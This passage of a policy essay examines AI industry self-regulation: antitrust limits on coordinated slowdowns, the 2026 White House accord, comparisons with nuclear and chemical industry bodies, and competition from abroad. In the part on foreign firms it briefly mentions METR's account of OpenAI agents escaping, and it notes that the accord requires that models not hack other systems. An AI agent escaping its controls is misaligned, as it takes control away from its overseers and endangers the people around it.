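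Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Public agreement among rivals is useful because each now knows that the others claim to want the same thing, but a company gives up little by agreeing in public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the danger worse but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. A limit on progress might keep the leading company in the lead, so Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

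Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The companies would therefore have to coordinate without the government, which raised a legal problem.

### Talking about safety and agreeing on speed

The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but according to Lawfare, they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output can fall into that group. A detailed pact about when companies may bring products to market could look like one, and the resemblance grows as the pact specifies more exactly who must pause and for how long.

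Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, responded within days. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he stressed that this was a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He argued that the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would then let the established companies cooperate (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

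Others doubted that the companies needed a waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. Several antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities had already said companies may share cybersecurity information. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind a waiver.

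Lehane and Amodei may have been discussing different things. Companies can probably already share information lawfully about a common danger, such as how an agent escaped. Agreeing to train the next model more slowly, as Amodei's second step required, is much riskier legally. By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators for an exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes it as a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, which is considerably more than a waiver for conversations. The administration called the request "moat-digging".

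On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit that accused the companies of coordinating to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The accusation doesn't prove that an agreement existed, but it gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives not to discuss a rival's plans, including at a hearing.

A government can set the limit itself. If a regulator heard evidence from every developer and then imposed the same rule on all of them, the companies would not need to agree with each other. A company can also slow down without its rivals' consent. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a six-week delay at Anthropic in November.

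### The White House accord

The government chose self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and six executives, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

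Under the accord, internal controls must cover training as well as use, and must ensure that models don't hack into other systems. An outside evaluator checks these controls and a board committee oversees them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work on standards.

None of these terms limits how fast a company may advance. If a company's evaluator finds a serious danger, the terms require only that the company fix the problem. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, Axios, 2026) described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

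All six companies made the same promise in the accord on the same day, so if five hire an evaluator and one doesn't, critics can easily identify the one that didn't. But two companies can both keep the promise with evaluators of very different quality, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that it may make sense to turn these steps into laws later, and that possibility is the main pressure on the signatories.

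### Two industries that policed themselves

Other industries have set up bodies of this kind after a disaster, with very different results. In response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, all the American companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year. INPO sends teams of engineers, including some from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants, and the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

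The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at any plant could close them all. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Pressure from other companies had not been enough on its own, but it had much more effect after the regulator acted.

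The chemical industry had its own disaster at Bhopal in 1984. In 1988 the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and communication with the public. Members reported their own progress. In the early years no outsider had to verify it, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and after joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary programme without sanctions attracts companies that want the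 reputation without doing the work. The inventory relied on factories' own estimates, and members may have differed from other companies in ways the study could not measure, but there was no sign that membership sped up improvement. The industry association that ran the programme later began to require outside certification.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
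| Who checks | Teams from INPO and other companies | The member itself | An outside evaluator that the company works with |
| Common standard | Yes, with grades | Shared codes, but no grades | Not yet |
| Cost of doing badly | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums | Very little | None stated |
| Regulator that can shut a member down | Yes | Only under separate environmental laws | None in the United States with a dedicated AI power |
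| What the public sees | Very little | General claims of progress | Whatever the company and its evaluator publish |

The accord has outside evaluators, which is an improvement on the early Responsible Care, but it has neither INPO's grades nor a regulator like the one behind INPO. It also has to work among companies that sell to the same customers, a difficulty INPO largely avoided. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers share the consequences of one company's accident only to the extent that the public and the government blame the whole industry for it. Amodei treated the Hugging Face breach as the whole industry's responsibility when he urged every developer to act as if the breach had been its own.

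INPO's grades have stayed confidential, which probably makes engineers more willing to admit faults. A similar body for AI could give its grades to a regulator as well as to the companies. Without a regulator, a company could leave the body after a bad grade.

### What rivals add

Competition also gives outsiders another organisation that understands the technology and gains when the truth comes out, which the Pentagon's critics lacked. Amazon's chief executive reportedly prompted the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon has its own AI models, so it had the expertise to find a fault and possibly a commercial reason to report one. But officials apparently acted on a competitor's warning without publishing the evidence. At a hearing, Anthropic could have questioned Amazon's researchers before losing two products.

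Rivals are most useful for exposing faults that only one company has. When all of them share a weakness, each has a reason to stay quiet, as the tobacco companies did about nicotine for decades. Liggett, the smallest of the main manufacturers, admitted in 1997 that smoking is addictive because it wanted to settle its lawsuits, and the others then found their position harder to defend. A regulator could encourage such admissions among AI developers by offering a lower penalty to the first company that reports a problem they all share.

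One company's action also makes it harder for the others to claim that they can't do the same. A company will struggle to persuade a legislator that outside evaluators can't safely work inside an AI company once a competitor has let them in. Anthropic promised in September to do this, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would too. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra similarly showed that a leading company could withhold a finished model and release a successor seven weeks later, so the next company that says it can't do so will have to explain why.

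In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in the theory, and the method works best for practices that recruits can see and care about. Amodei also concedes that a company has the most influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

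A safety practice that requires little sacrifice will spread more easily this way than one that means losing a year of progress. Amodei now wants legislation for the practices that require larger sacrifices, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

### Firms abroad

A committee in Washington or London can't compel a Chinese developer to testify. Some American officials therefore treat foreign competition as a reason not to restrain companies at home. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to a whole country, and its strength depends on how far behind the foreign companies are.

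Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, testified that American models once had a lead of 12 to 18 months over foreign ones. According to Just Security, he said the lead had narrowed to between four and six months, partly because of "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. If that is right, Anthropic's six-week delay used up a quarter to a third of the lead, assuming foreign companies kept the same pace. A year-long pause would use up all of it. But slower American progress would also give foreign developers less to copy, so the lead might shrink more slowly than this.

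Both countries can learn from the testimony that they are close, which is the kind of information that increases the danger in the race models. The testimony may also have been necessary, since Congress can't decide whether the risk of a pause is acceptable without some idea of the gap, and a closed session would have kept the figure from the public as well as from China.

Countries can set conditions on sales within their borders, as the EU does, and these also apply to foreign companies that want to sell there. Such conditions work badly for models with published weights, because anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer can't monitor how people use it.

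Developers can learn about a shared danger from evidence published in another country, without needing a subpoena. Chinese engineers can read METR's account of how OpenAI's agents escaped and check whether their own models behave in the same way. But they may not believe it. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. A finding may be more persuasive abroad if foreign researchers can repeat the test behind it, and if it doesn't come with a demand that would burden only them. In a small step towards exchanging such findings, the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei.
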